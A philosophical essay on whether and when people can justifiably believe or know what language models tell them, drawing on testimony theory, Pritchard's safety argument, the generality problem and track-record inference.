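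Whether a language model counts as an instrument matters much more to an anti-reductionist than to a reductionist. Sanford Goldberg argues that relying on a thermometer is only as reasonable as your own grounds for doing so, such as its observed record or your reasons for trusting its maker. If a language model is an instrument in this sense, nobody has a presumptive right to believe it, and the anti-reductionist has to look for the same evidence as the reductionist. The classification also affects who is responsible when a model gives a false birth year, since Sparrow and Flenady hold that a machine's output can justify a belief only if a human vouches for it.

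Suppose, as Bell proposes, that the model is a testifier. What would each theory then allow a listener to believe?

### A high average

The model gave 1821 as the surveyor's birth year. A global reductionist could reason that, since most of the model's statements are true, the surveyor was probably born that year.

A model might get 95 of every 100 questions on common topics, where 99% of its answers are true, and the other five on rare topics, where a third of its answers are true. About 96% of all its answers would then be true. A listener who relied on this average would be 96% confident in the model's answer about the surveyor, although its record on rare topics supports only about 33% confidence.

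The 96% average also depends on the mix of questions that the model's users usually ask. If half of a genealogist's questions are about rare topics, only about 66% of the answers she gets from the same model will be true.

Fricker objects to global reductionism because testimony is not one uniform kind of thing, so we should ask about its reliability subject by subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of friends who are probably very reliable about what music they like, but less so about politics. Judging each speaker separately deals with part of the problem for people, because most people only claim to know about a limited range of things. But a single AI model will answer questions about music, politics, earthquakes and surveyors. Fricker's objection therefore applies within one source, and identifying that source does little to address it.

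A sensible compromise is for the listener to define the subject as the narrowest class of questions for which they have evidence. "Rivers" is too broad, because GPT-5 was clearly more accurate on famous rivers than on obscure ones, so the definition has to account for how much people have written about the topic. But if the listener keeps narrowing it, the subject will contain only this surveyor's birth year, on which the model has no track record. Someone who knew only that a question came from the usual mix could reasonably use the 96%, but a listener who has read the question nearly always knows more than that.

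### Reasons about this topic

Local reductionism requires evidence that the speaker is reliable on this occasion, so average reliability is not enough. The surveyor would need a reason to think that the model is reliable about minor Portuguese map-makers. A historian who had checked its answers about a dozen of them might have such a reason. But most people who ask about a subject do so because they don't know it, so they are badly placed to judge how reliable the model is on it.

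Fricker suggests that listeners assess a speaker by looking for the best explanation of what the speaker said. If a friend says she saw flying saucers, she might be joking, mistaken or right, and you should believe her only if the best explanation is that she is sincere and competent. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, argues that this method fails with language models because a listener can't read their tone or motives, and they respond whether or not they can answer correctly.

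Some current models, such as Gemini 4 Argon, mostly decline to answer instead of guessing, so an answer from one of them is some evidence that it learned the fact. DuVall's argument still applies to a model that guesses freely. Such a model may have given 1821 because it learned the date or because 1821 is a plausible year, and the sentence would be the same either way.

The listener can largely rule out that the model is guessing about the earthquake. Even without knowing the date, the listener can know that historians have written a great deal about the earthquake, which is a reason to think the model has learned when it happened. Many listeners have this kind of reason, but it is rough because they can misjudge how much has been written about a topic. To someone who has never studied biology, the Krebs cycle (a series of reactions by which cells release energy from food) may sound as obscure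 as the surveyor, but every biochemistry textbook covers it.

### Test scores as testimony

A listener with no reasons of their own to trust a model could look up its test results, such as its AA-Omniscience score, but they would have only the word of the testing company, Artificial Analysis, for that score. Reductionism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, excludes reasons that are "themselves ultimately based on testimony", so the score doesn't seem to give the listener the kind of reason it requires.

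The word "ultimately" allows a listener to rely on Bill if they have independent evidence about him. They could ask two models a few dozen checkable questions and see whether the scores match the published ranking, or consider what a testing company would lose if competitors caught it inventing results. Fricker could hardly object, since she accepts that adults already rely on a picture of the world they got largely from other people. A reductionist who rejected such evidence would also have to reject most of what adults believe about medicine.

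The test uses AI to write questions and mark answers, so the listener's grounds for believing one model rest partly on the work of other models. This isn't viciously circular, because the questions come from authoritative sources and comparing an answer with the correct one is much easier than recalling the correct one. But somebody has to check that these systems write and mark well, and the listener takes that on trust too.

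Sparrow and Flenady view such evidence more favourably, because they think a machine's output needs a human to vouch for it anyway. The voucher usually needs a way to tell whether the machine is working properly, and enough standing, such as a record of sound judgement, for others to judge whether to rely on them. They don't need to understand how the machine works if they have observed it to be reliable over time. A good testing company could meet these conditions, but only for the kinds of questions it has tested, and nobody at Artificial Analysis has vouched for what a model says about the surveyor.

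So a reductionist may use test scores. The scores' main weakness as evidence is that the tests cover the wrong questions, which would be just as much of a problem if the listener had run them.

### Does the presumption of truth extend to AI?

Anti-reductionists can skip the search for evidence if the presumptive right to believe what people say also covers the output of models. Whether it does depends on what justifies that right.

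Reid based it on people's natural tendencies to speak the truth and to believe others. People clearly tend to believe chatbots too. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues argue in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that smooth conversation and the habit of seeing human qualities in a chatbot can lead some users to trust it too much. But a model has no natural tendency to speak the truth. Its answer to a question about the surveyor may take little more than style from the people who wrote its training text.

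According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reid's argument also relies on people having some sense of when not to trust a speaker. People have much less evidence for making that judgment when the speaker sounds the same whether it is right or wrong.

Burge's justification is more abstract, since it appeals to the rational source that intelligible speech seems to have. A follower of Burge could say that a model is rational enough to count, or that its words ultimately come from the rational people who wrote its training text. Neither reply helps much with the surveyor. Even a perfectly rational being wouldn't know his birth year without having come across it. Freiman rejects the idea that a chatbot's output is the joint testimony of the people whose text went into it, because they never intended to testify to it. A simpler objection here is that perhaps none of them ever wrote that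 the surveyor was born in 1821.

Graham's version looks more promising because it relies partly on speakers' concern for their reputation, and AI developers have reputations to protect. But reputational pressure only works on errors that somebody notices. Users would complain if a model gave the wrong date for the Lisbon earthquake, but probably not if it gave the wrong birth year for the surveyor. Graham's reasoning therefore supports a presumption on topics that many users can check, and gives much weaker support on others.

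### What does a known weakness defeat?

Even if we grant the presumption, a listener who learns that the model is often wrong about rare topics, and that it sounds the same whether it is right or wrong, has a reason for doubt. That reason could defeat the presumption for every answer the model gives, only for answers the listener recognises as being about rare topics, or for any answer the listener can't classify.

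DuVall argues that a listener who thinks about how a model produces its answers, by choosing probable strings of words, may always have a defeater for them. But knowing the mechanism isn't enough to show that an answer is likely to be wrong, since the same mechanism produces the right date for the Lisbon earthquake almost every time. And if a weakness in one area defeated everything a source said, you couldn't believe a cardiologist about hearts after learning that she is usually wrong about football. Common and rare topics are sometimes harder to tell apart than hearts and football, and you have good reason for doubt when you can't tell which kind you're asking about, but often you can tell.

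If the doubt defeats only answers that the listener recognises as being about rare topics, the listener can believe the date of the earthquake and doubt the birth year. This also fits the usual idea of a defeater as a reason that the listener actually has, but it rewards ignorance. If a biochemist and a novice ask about the same enzyme, the biochemist should doubt the answer because she knows that hardly anyone has studied the enzyme, while the novice may believe it because he has no idea how much has been written.

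An anti-reductionist could accept this result, since what is reasonable to believe depends on the believer's evidence. Hume's Indian prince was reasonable in doubting reports of frost because of what he didn't know. But the novice knows that the model has a weak area and that his question might fall inside it. He is like the reader of a reference book whose editor made up many of the obscure entries and printed them in the same typeface as the rest. A reader who knows this and can't tell whether an entry is obscure has a reason to doubt it, even if nothing in it looks wrong.

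This favours the view that the doubt extends to any answer the listener can't classify. It needs one amendment, because doubt comes in degrees. Let *p* be the probability, given what the listener knows, that the topic is common. If 99% of the model's answers on common topics are true and a third of its answers on rare ones are, the probability that this answer is true is

0.99*p* + 0.33(1 − *p*)

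To be at least 90% confident in the answer, the listener has to be about 86% confident that the topic is common. For 80% confidence in the answer, they need to be about 71% confident that the topic is common, and for a better-than-even chance that the answer is right, only about 26%. If the listener can't tell whether the topic is common, the answer might therefore be good enough to use when little is at stake, but not when a mistake would be serious.

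One could object that this turns anti-reductionism into reductionism, since the listener now needs a positive reason to think the topic is common. The anti-reductionist can reply that the listener needs this reason only to answer a doubt. Learning that Phillip had just read the airline rules removed the doubt about him, but it doesn't follow that we generally need such evidence to believe people. The reply is sound, but the two theories still differ little in practice for a listener who knows about uneven reliability.

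Goldberg and David Henderson require listeners to be alert to defeaters, which in principle covers someone who has never heard that the source's reliability is uneven. DuVall doubts that alertness helps much with AI. A chatbot has no body language, and we can't easily judge its answer by asking whether we would have reached the same conclusion in its place, as we might with another person.

These limits apply to monitoring the speaker. A listener can also monitor the question, by asking how much people are likely to have written about the topic and whether the answer could have changed recently. But only someone who already knows that these things affect a model's accuracy would think to ask, so alertness has to include some knowledge of how this kind of source fails. A user who listens only for the usual signs, such as hesitation or evasiveness, will notice nothing wrong with the surveyor's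 birth year.

### What a hybrid view requires of both sides

A model's general reputation for accuracy may be enough to meet the modest requirement that Lackey's hybrid theory places on the listener. The theory also requires the speaker to be reliable, which is harder to assess. If we judge the model on everything it says, it counts as reliable, and the theory would then not rule out believing an answer that has a one-in-three chance of being true. So we should judge the model's reliability by topic.

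Lackey also requires an environment suited to reliable testimony, and DuVall argues that conversations with language models don't meet this condition. In Lackey's example, Marvin asks Alfred what city he is in, and Alfred truthfully says Smithville. Unknown to Marvin, everyone else in Smithville would have lied to him, so his belief is true only by luck. DuVall thinks someone talking to a language model is in a similar environment because models are unreliable on so many topics.

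The comparison works for only some questions. Marvin could easily have asked somebody else, but a person who wants to know about the Lisbon earthquake wouldn't easily have asked about an obscure surveyor instead. If she had asked about another famous earthquake, she would probably have got another true answer. The environment is worse when a conversation can easily move from a common topic to a rare one, such as from a famous battle to one of its junior officers.

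An advantage of the hybrid view is that it places demands on the speaker as well as the listener. A model can meet the speaker's condition either by becoming more accurate on rare topics or by declining to answer questions about them. If Sparrow and Flenady are right that we can't hold a machine responsible, its developer is responsible for ensuring that it meets this condition. In later work that Freiman and Miller discuss, Goldberg moves some way towards this position by accepting that the norms guiding an instrument's makers can give its users legitimate expectations of it.

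### Where the theories agree and differ

The theories give much the same advice to a listener who knows about uneven reliability and can classify the question. The listener should believe what the model says about the date of the Lisbon earthquake, but should not believe what it says about the surveyor's birth year without further support. The reductionist says the listener has a good reason to believe the model only in the first case. The anti-reductionist says the listener has answered the doubt about the model only in the first case. On Lackey's view, the model is reliable about the earthquake's date and probably not about the surveyor's birth year.

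The theories differ over people who don't know that a model's accuracy varies by topic. Suppose a teenager who has never heard this asks a model about the surveyor and believes the answer, 1821. If Burge's principle covers AI models, she is entitled to believe it. On Graham's version she probably isn't, because the conditions that support the presumption are missing for this topic. A local reductionist would say she isn't justified, because she has no reason to think the model is reliable about surveyors.

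Lackey's answer depends on whether the model is guessing, which the teenager can't tell. If it is, her belief isn't justified. If the parish history was in the training text and the model reliably learned what it says, the model meets the speaker's side of the requirement, and her belief may be justified. The local reductionist would give the same answer in both cases, because the teenager has the same evidence.

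## Can a true answer from such a source count as knowledge?

Suppose the surveyor really was born in 1821, but the model gave that year only because it was plausible. A listener who believes the answer has a true belief, but most philosophers would say she doesn't know when he was born, because she is right by luck. Ernest Sosa calls a performance "apt" when it succeeds through competence, and *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that a language model's output can be accurate without being apt.

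The date of the Lisbon earthquake is a harder case. The model almost never gets it wrong, but the answer comes from the same source in the same voice as the guess about the surveyor. Does a listener who believes it know when the earthquake happened? (Whether the model itself knows anything is a separate question. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, approach it by working out what the standard definitions of knowledge would mean for a language model.)

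### Pritchard's argument from safety

Duncan Pritchard, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (2026) that no one can gain knowledge just by trusting generative AI, even if nearly everything it produces is true.

Pritchard starts from the idea that trusting a person takes more than relying on them. If you know that your tax adviser is careless but that his boss audits his work, you can rely on his figures without trusting him. Pritchard thinks AI can't deserve the trust we place in people, because it has no beliefs to express sincerely. It might still deserve the kind of trust we place in a car or a parachute. But every kind of trust involves reliance, so if we can't properly rely on AI, it is untrustworthy in every sense.

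The next step is that we can properly rely on something only if the outcome we want is safe, meaning it could not easily fail to happen. Someone watching television in a penthouse is safe from a fatal fall, but someone dangling from the side of the building isn't, even if he keeps his grip.

A source can have a high success rate without being safe in this sense. Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail every time anyone pulls the cord. He calls it reliable but unsafe, and says nobody should trust it. His *AI and Bullshit* (2026) also describes an alarm clock that works 99% of the time but occasionally doesn't go off, for no apparent reason, so someone with an important interview the next day shouldn't rely on it.

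He then argues that knowledge requires safety, so you know something only if you formed your belief in a way that could not easily have produced a false one. If you hold a national lottery ticket and conclude from the odds alone that it has lost, you are almost certainly right, but you don't know it, because you would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. This fits the intuition that a friend who tore up their ticket because of the odds would seem foolish. If you read the result in a respected newspaper, you do know, because newspapers take great care to print the right numbers.

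The last premise is that generative AI is unsafe. Models hallucinate, sometimes inventing sources to support what they say, and usually retract the claim as soon as a user objects. Pritchard infers that these are the errors of a model trained to imitate what an expert would say, rather than those of a confused expert or a liar. The model's answers are therefore true by default, but it can easily produce a false one. He also mentions systems that describe one image correctly and get another badly wrong, although people can't tell the two apart. In a talk at UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), Nikolaj Pedersen used similar errors to argue that many true beliefs based on AI are unsafe.

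It follows that if your only basis for a belief is that generative AI said so, the belief isn't knowledge. Pritchard limits this conclusion to current generative AI, and allows that people can gain knowledge with AI's help if they also have independent support, for example from checking what it says.

### Does safety matter more than the odds?

Pritchard's paper came out in August 2026, so philosophers have had little time to reply, but some steps in its argument are open to question.

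The parachute example is weaker than it looks, because we may refuse to use a parachute with a 99% success rate simply because it fails too often. Someone who made 100 jumps with it would have a 63% chance of at least one failure. Pritchard says that skydivers carry a second parachute so that they couldn't easily be left without a working one, not because the first has a low success rate. But a second parachute also raises the probability that at least one will work. If each fails once in 100 jumps and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. The practice therefore doesn't show whether skydivers care about safety in his sense or just about probability.

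The lottery is a better example because we can make the odds as long as we like. If a ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning, a newspaper may be more likely than that to misprint the result. We would still say that someone who reads the result in the newspaper knows the ticket lost, and that someone who only worked out the odds doesn't. Knowledge seems to depend on something other than probability, and safety is a reasonable candidate.

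Piller (2019), in *Beware of Safety*, argues that a belief's being safely true serves no epistemic interest that we can recognise. In his view, we want the believer to be safe from error, able to get right answers to the questions that interest them. The difference is large when a source is unevenly reliable. A genealogist's belief about the earthquake could be safe even though she is in constant danger of error as she asks the same model about one obscure ancestor after another.

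### One method or several?

A parachute can have a 99% success rate in another way. Suppose a shop sells 100 identical-looking packs, of which 99 contain perfect parachutes and one contains old blankets. A skydiver buys one of the good packs. Her parachute could easily have failed to open if we mean a parachute from that shop, but not if we mean the particular one on her back.

A model whose reliability varies by topic is more like the shop than the parachute with the design flaw. Pritchard treats it like the parachute, as though every answer could easily have been false. But when asked about the earthquake, a model gives nearly all the probability to the right year, so it would almost certainly give the same answer if the listener asked again. If the earthquake had struck a year earlier, thousands of books would have given that date and the model would have learned it instead. A model that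 is guessing about the surveyor might give 1834 next time. Even if it gave 1821 every time, the surveyor could easily have been born in 1822, and the model would still have given 1821.

The listener's belief about the earthquake looks safe if we describe her method as "asking the model about a heavily documented event". If we describe it as "asking the model", she could easily have got a false answer, though to a different question. Pritchard's paper does not divide a model's answers by topic, and his conclusion about the earthquake depends on the broader description.

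Pritchard seems to do so because of how the model works. He says that an honest person's assertions have a systematic, though fallible, connection with the truth, while AI learns only from people's responses to the world and never from the world itself. But historians also know the date of Lisbon's fall from documents, and the model's answer has a systematic connection with the event through the same documents and the books that repeat them. A model's readiness to retract an answer doesn't show that the answer was fragile either, because a model that gives way whenever someone objects would retract true answers too.

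Two answers can come from different methods even if the same mechanism produces both. Suppose a thermometer is accurate up to 50°C but shows 20°C at any higher temperature. You can learn the temperature of your living room from it, but not that of a kiln.

Even on common topics, some users might still easily have received a false answer instead of a true one. As mentioned earlier, a checker found much less support for GPT-5's descriptions of famous disasters in Chinese than in English. Someone who switches between the two languages could easily have asked in Chinese, but someone who speaks only English could not so easily have received those errors.

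### The generality problem

The difficulty of deciding whether the process behind a belief is "asking the model" or something narrower is an instance of the generality problem, best known as an objection to reliabilism. Reliabilists explain knowledge or justification by how dependably a belief-forming process leads to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to a 1931 note by F. P. Ramsey, who counted a true belief as knowledge if the believer was certain of it and had reached it in a reliable way. In the most widely discussed modern version, a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it.

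Reliabilism assesses a belief by the reliability of the process that produced it, and Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, ask which process that is. Smith looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple nearby. The particular events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so only a type of process can have a success rate, and these events belong to endlessly many types. Smith is forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She is also recognising a maple by its distinctive leaves, which is very reliable, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (here, a window), which is generally unreliable. Reliabilists can't assess her belief until they specify which type counts.

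Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must be principled, give plausible verdicts and stay true to the spirit of reliabilism. The third condition rules out simply sorting beliefs by whether they have good evidence. They compare an unprincipled choice to someone claiming that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, and deciding what is suitable only after seeing which horse won.

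Conee and Feldman argue that everyday types of belief-forming process are too broad. A quick glance is enough to tell you that there is a tree in the garden, but not how many leaves it has. Very narrow types can make bad reasoning count as reliable. Suppose Jones thinks that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. If only elm leaves look like that, then going from exactly this sight to exactly this belief never leads to error, but Jones's reasoning is still nonsense. They call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

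The listener who learns the date of the earthquake has the same problem. Her method can be described as believing a computer, believing this model, believing this model about history, or believing this model about a famous disaster. At the rates imagined earlier, 96% of the model's answers are true overall and 99% are true on common topics. If we choose the narrower description because we already think she knows the date, we are assuming the conclusion that the description was supposed to help us reach.

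Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, looks at this problem in AI systems. One of his examples is an image-recognition system that identified vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but got 97% of possible poses wrong, mistaking an overturned school bus for a snowplough. He thinks people can get justified beliefs from such systems within the range where they work well, even if the systems are unreliable when measured over all possible inputs.

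Buijsman argues that most accounts of process types rule out an obvious solution, which is to divide "believing the system" into narrower processes. These accounts classify processes by what happens in the believer's mind, and a user who sees only the output does the same thing every time. Dividing processes by everything that affects their success makes them too narrow. Someone who "multiplies" by adding gets 2 × 2 right, so if the type contains only that problem, the method counts as perfectly reliable.

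Buijsman therefore keeps the broad process but measures its reliability over a limited range, which depends on what the person believes and on which inputs resemble the actual one. For language models, this would probably justify the belief about the earthquake but not the one about the surveyor. But we can't use wording to decide which questions are alike, because "When was Napoleon born?" has the same form as the question about the surveyor. The range has to depend on how much people have written about each man.

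Buijsman warns against choosing the range by looking at where the system succeeds. We can avoid this by using the amount of writing on a topic, which we can estimate from page views or mentions before checking any answers. The boundary between common and rare topics isn't sharp, but Conee and Feldman accept that a solution may be vague. This is a good reason to prefer the narrower method for language models, though it doesn't solve the general problem.

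### Barns and façades

The narrower method may not satisfy someone who thinks that listeners must be able to tell good answers from bad ones. Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, gives the classic example. Henry is driving through the countryside and identifies a building as a barn. He has good eyesight and a clear view, and the barn is real, so we would normally say he knows it is a barn. We then learn that the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry hasn't seen one yet, but if there had been a façade on that spot, he would have called it a barn. Most people who hear this no longer want to say he knows it is a barn.

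Goldman's explanation is that you know something only if you can distinguish the actual situation from any relevant alternative in which it is false. Henry could always have been looking at a façade, but the façades in the district make that possibility relevant. Goldman deliberately leaves open what makes an alternative relevant. He asks, for instance, whether the possibility would still be relevant if the only façades were in Sweden.

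Suppose the teenager who has never heard that a model's accuracy varies asks about the earthquake and believes the answer. She can't tell an invented answer from a correct one. Does she know the date?

Henry could easily have been wrong about what he believed, as could Marvin among the liars of Smithville. The teenager could easily have got a false answer to a different question, but probably not to the one asked.

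In another of Goldman's examples, Oscar sees a dachshund in a field and believes that it is a dog. Wolves also visit the field, and Oscar would mistake a wolf for a dog. He still knows that the dachshund is a dog, because he bases his belief on its sausage-like shape and droopy ears, which a wolf would not have. The possibility of a mistake counts against his knowledge only if the other animal would look the same, or very similar, and lead him to the same belief.

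Goldman applied this idea only to perceptual beliefs that don't involve inference. If we extend it to testimony, it matters why the listener believes the answer. If the teenager believes whatever the model says confidently, she would also have believed an invented answer about the surveyor. Another listener, who believes the date partly because she knows how famous the earthquake is, would have had less reason to believe an answer about the surveyor. On this view, she can know the date and the teenager may not, although they asked the same question and got the same answer.

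Whether the teenager knows the date may then depend on what else she tends to ask. If she uses the model only for homework, her school's curriculum keeps her to topics that appear in many textbooks. The rare topics are then like barn façades in Sweden, too far away to affect what she knows, and she may know the date even if she can't tell common topics from rare ones. A genealogist who believes everything the model says is in Henry's position, because half of her questions are about obscure people. Her interest in surveyors could therefore keep her from knowing the date of the Lisbon earthquake, which is no stranger than Henry losing his knowledge because of the road he took.

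Edward Craig's 1990 account of the good informant also supports requiring discrimination. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) explains that, on this account, a good informant must be competent and must also give a detectable sign that the inquirer can use to judge whether to rely on them. The model is competent about the earthquake, but its tone gives no such sign, so the listener has to recognise that the topic is common and use that instead.

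The table shows who knows what according to each view, assuming the answer is true and a 96% success rate is high enough for a reliabilist.

| View | Earthquake, listener knows it is a common topic | Earthquake, listener can't tell | Surveyor, lucky guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliabilist, counting all the model's answers | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| Reliabilist, counting answers on similar topics | Knows | Knows | Doesn't know |
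| Safety theorist, method is "asking the model" | Knows only if the topic's fame counts as independent support | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
| Safety theorist, method includes how well documented the topic is | Knows | Knows | Doesn't know |
| Discrimination required | Knows | Doesn't know if she might easily ask about rare topics | Doesn't know |

If reliability is measured over all the model's answers, a lucky guess counts as knowledge, which is a good reason to reject that version of reliabilism. The entry about independent support matters most for Pritchard's argument that trusting AI doesn't give you knowledge when the AI is your only basis for the belief. A listener who believes the date because models are accurate about famous events has a further basis, even though she hasn't checked the date. If that is enough, his conclusion doesn't apply to her, and it restricts careful listeners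 much less than the title of his paper suggests.

### Knowing, believing and acting

A listener can be justified in believing something without knowing it. Goldman notes that Henry's evidence is the same whether or not there are façades nearby, so his justification for believing that he sees a barn doesn't change. Buijsman discusses a similar case from David Henderson and Terence Horgan, in which Athena has years of experience with barns and then enters a district full of façades. Her way of recognising barns often fails there, but intuitively her beliefs are still justified. Similarly, the historian who had checked the model on a dozen minor map-makers might be justified in believing that the surveyor was born in 1821. But if the model was guessing this time, she wouldn't know the surveyor's birth year, even if the answer was correct.

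Ted Mark proposes a stricter test for justification, according to the UC Irvine conference programme. He treats a language model as a reporter of what some authority would say. A listener's belief is justified if an authority on the subject has asserted the claim, the model reliably reports what the authority meant, and the listener justifiably believes that the model is reliable in this way. A belief about the earthquake's date can pass this test. The historian's belief that the surveyor was born in 1821 would fail if nobody had ever written that, because the model would have had nothing to report.

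Reasonable action requires even less. Pritchard holds that relying on something is appropriate only when the outcome is safe, but on a burning plane it would be perfectly reasonable to jump with his 99% parachute. What it is reasonable to do depends on how likely you are to be right and on what you stand to gain or lose. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is true, *b* the benefit of acting on it if it is true, and *c* the cost if it is false. Acting on it is better than doing nothing when

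*pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*

If the answer about the surveyor has a one-in-three chance of being true, acting on it is worthwhile only if the gain when it is true is more than twice the loss when it is false. A genealogist looking for his baptism could reasonably start with the parish register for 1821, because she might save an afternoon if the model is right and would lose ten minutes if it is wrong. She doesn't have to believe that he was born that year, let alone know it. A stonemason would be unreasonable to carve 1821 on the surveyor's memorial with no other evidence. Even with the earthquake, where the answer is almost certainly true, a stonemason should look up the date before carving it, because checking takes a minute and a mistake would be permanent.

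## What does a good record on one topic show about another?

Nobody can look everything up, so people usually check a few of a source's answers and trust it on the rest. A traveller who finds that a guidebook is right about three restaurants she knows will probably believe it about a fourth. She is using track-record inference, which means concluding that a source is right on what you can't check because it was right on what you could. People make the same inference when they test a model on the Lisbon earthquake and the Battle of Waterloo, then believe what it says about a surveyor they can't look up.

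Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* (2025) explains why we can infer an ordinary source's reliability on one topic from its record on another, and argues that this inference can easily go wrong with chatbots. Magnus calls the method "calibration", but in work on AI that word usually means the match between stated confidence and accuracy. In that sense, if a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

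### The argument from coincidence

A listener can check only the answers she already knew, and these aren't a random sample of the source's answers. So it may seem doubtful that a good record on them shows the source is reliable on other topics. Magnus replies that it would be a coincidence if the source were reliable only where she already knew the answers.

Suppose a field consists of 100 questions, ranked from easiest to hardest, and a source knows every answer up to some point and none after it. The listener has no idea where that point is, so she treats all 101 possibilities as equally likely, from knowing nothing to knowing everything. She knows the first 20 answers herself, and the source gets all 20 right. That leaves 81 possibilities, and the source's knowledge stops at question 20 in only one of them. The source therefore has an 80 in 81 chance of getting question 21 right.

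The same reasoning gives much less support for trusting the source on questions further beyond the listener's knowledge. The source has a 41 in 81 chance, or about a half, of getting question 60 right, and only a 1 in 81 chance of getting question 100 right. So even for an ordinary source, a good record gives the strongest evidence about questions just beyond what the listener knows.

The argument also assumes that the limits of the source's knowledge are unrelated to the limits of the listener's. That is often reasonable with people, since a plumber and a customer usually learn about boilers in different ways. But a model's reliability on a topic depends heavily on how much people have written about it, and so does what most listeners know. Someone who learned history from school and popular books knows about the events those books cover, which are also the events that appear most often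 in training text. The model therefore tends to be unreliable on the same events she knows little about. A listener with unusual knowledge, such as the surveyor's great-granddaughter, is better placed to test the model where it is likely to fail.

Magnus doubts the inference for a different reason. He thinks a chatbot lacks the kind of expertise people have, so a good answer on one topic is only weak evidence that its next answer will be right.

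### The James–Rudner–Douglas thesis

Magnus's example comes from his own field. Philosophers of science have written a lot about the argument from inductive risk, which says roughly that scientists should consider the consequences of being wrong when deciding how much evidence is enough. The "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis" is a related idea, but only a handful of papers use that name, including three by Magnus.

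When Magnus asked ChatGPT to describe the thesis, it replied that it had no information. When he first asked about inductive risk, the answer could be pretty good. But when he then asked how inductive risk was related to the thesis, ChatGPT produced several paragraphs that were often terrible. A reader who knew about inductive risk but not the thesis would have checked the good answer and then believed the bad one.

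In this case, checking the source also made it less reliable. A chatbot's reply depends on the whole conversation so far, and the earlier questions led ChatGPT to invent an answer where it would otherwise have abstained. Testing a thermometer in boiling water, by contrast, doesn't usually make it misread room temperature. A listener can reduce the problem by asking the question that matters in a new conversation.

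The example, now dated, worked with ChatGPT 3.5 from its release in late 2022 through 2023. Some recent models abstain far more often, but when GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't have the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more often than it abstains. A model like that could explain a famous idea well and then guess about a related but obscure one.

Track records also go out of date. Magnus points out that developers keep changing their chatbots, sometimes between major updates. If a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, it may have improved generally, or the developer may have fixed only that answer. A record from last year's tests may describe a model that the chatbot no longer uses.

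### Experts outside their field

Judging reliability from a track record works better for people than for AI because human competence comes in clusters. Someone who can answer twenty hard questions about proteins has almost certainly studied biochemistry and learned a lot about its other topics. Listeners can also often tell roughly where a person's competence ends from their job title and degrees.

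An inference from one topic to another can still fail. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) discusses experts who pass judgment in fields where they lack competence. Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold, but studies didn't find these effects. Anyone who believed Pauling about vitamin C because of his record in chemistry made much the same mistake as someone who trusts a model about surveyors because of its record on earthquakes.

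Ballantyne rejects the argument that an expert's good record in their own field suggests a similarly good one elsewhere, citing research into how well people carry skills from one setting to another. In a 1908 experiment that other researchers repeated in 1941, boys fired BB guns at an underwater target. Boys who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth.

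That was a small change, and people often fail when the change is larger. Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems with pencil and paper at school. In another study, professional historians interpreted documents about the Battle of Lexington better than high school students did, and specialists in American history did better than other historians. Skills do carry over, but less so the more the new task differs from the old one. Ballantyne compares an expert who makes judgments outside their field to a classical pianist who claims to play jazz like Oscar Peterson without having studied it. We should ask for evidence of skill in the new field before believing either of them.

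Uneven reliability isn't unique to machines, and experts outside their field may not hesitate either. A local historian might hesitate over the surveyor, but a famous scientist speaking in public may sound equally sure about everything. Ballantyne cites the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who are ignorant of a subject tend not to realise it, and says that experts who trespass on other fields are "not timid or self-doubting".

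The limits of a person's competence can also be hard to see. In Ballantyne's example, the question of what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous draws on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, and a listener may not realise that a geologist has reached the limit of what geology can settle. A conversation with a chatbot can cross such a limit without any obvious sign, as when Magnus moved from inductive risk to the thesis.

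Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that experts can justify trespassing on other fields more often than most philosophers have recognised, but only if they also have a good sense of how and to whom they should defer. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, reports a guideline from Mikkel Gerken that experts speaking outside their field should qualify what they say if listeners may take it for expert testimony. A source's good record on one topic is better evidence of its reliability on another when the source follows this guideline. If a chemist always warns you when she is speaking outside chemistry, you have some reason to believe her when she gives no warning. Similarly, you have some reason to believe a model's answer if the model reliably abstains when it would otherwise have to guess.

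### What twenty right answers can show

A small calculation shows how little a record on common topics can reveal about rare ones. Suppose a listener is considering two hypotheses about a model:

- U (uniform): 95% of its answers are true on every topic.
- J (jagged): 95% of its answers are true on common topics, but only 40% on rare ones.

She starts by thinking the model is equally likely to be 95% or 40% accurate on rare topics, so her expected accuracy for it on those topics is the average, 67.5%.

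She now asks twenty questions on common topics, and the model gets them all right. By Bayes' theorem, she should multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of what she observed if that hypothesis is true, and then rescale the results to add up to 100%. Twenty right answers are equally probable under both hypotheses, at 0.95²⁰ or about 36%. She therefore still thinks U and J equally likely and still expects 67.5% accuracy on rare topics, and another thousand right answers on common topics wouldn't change that.

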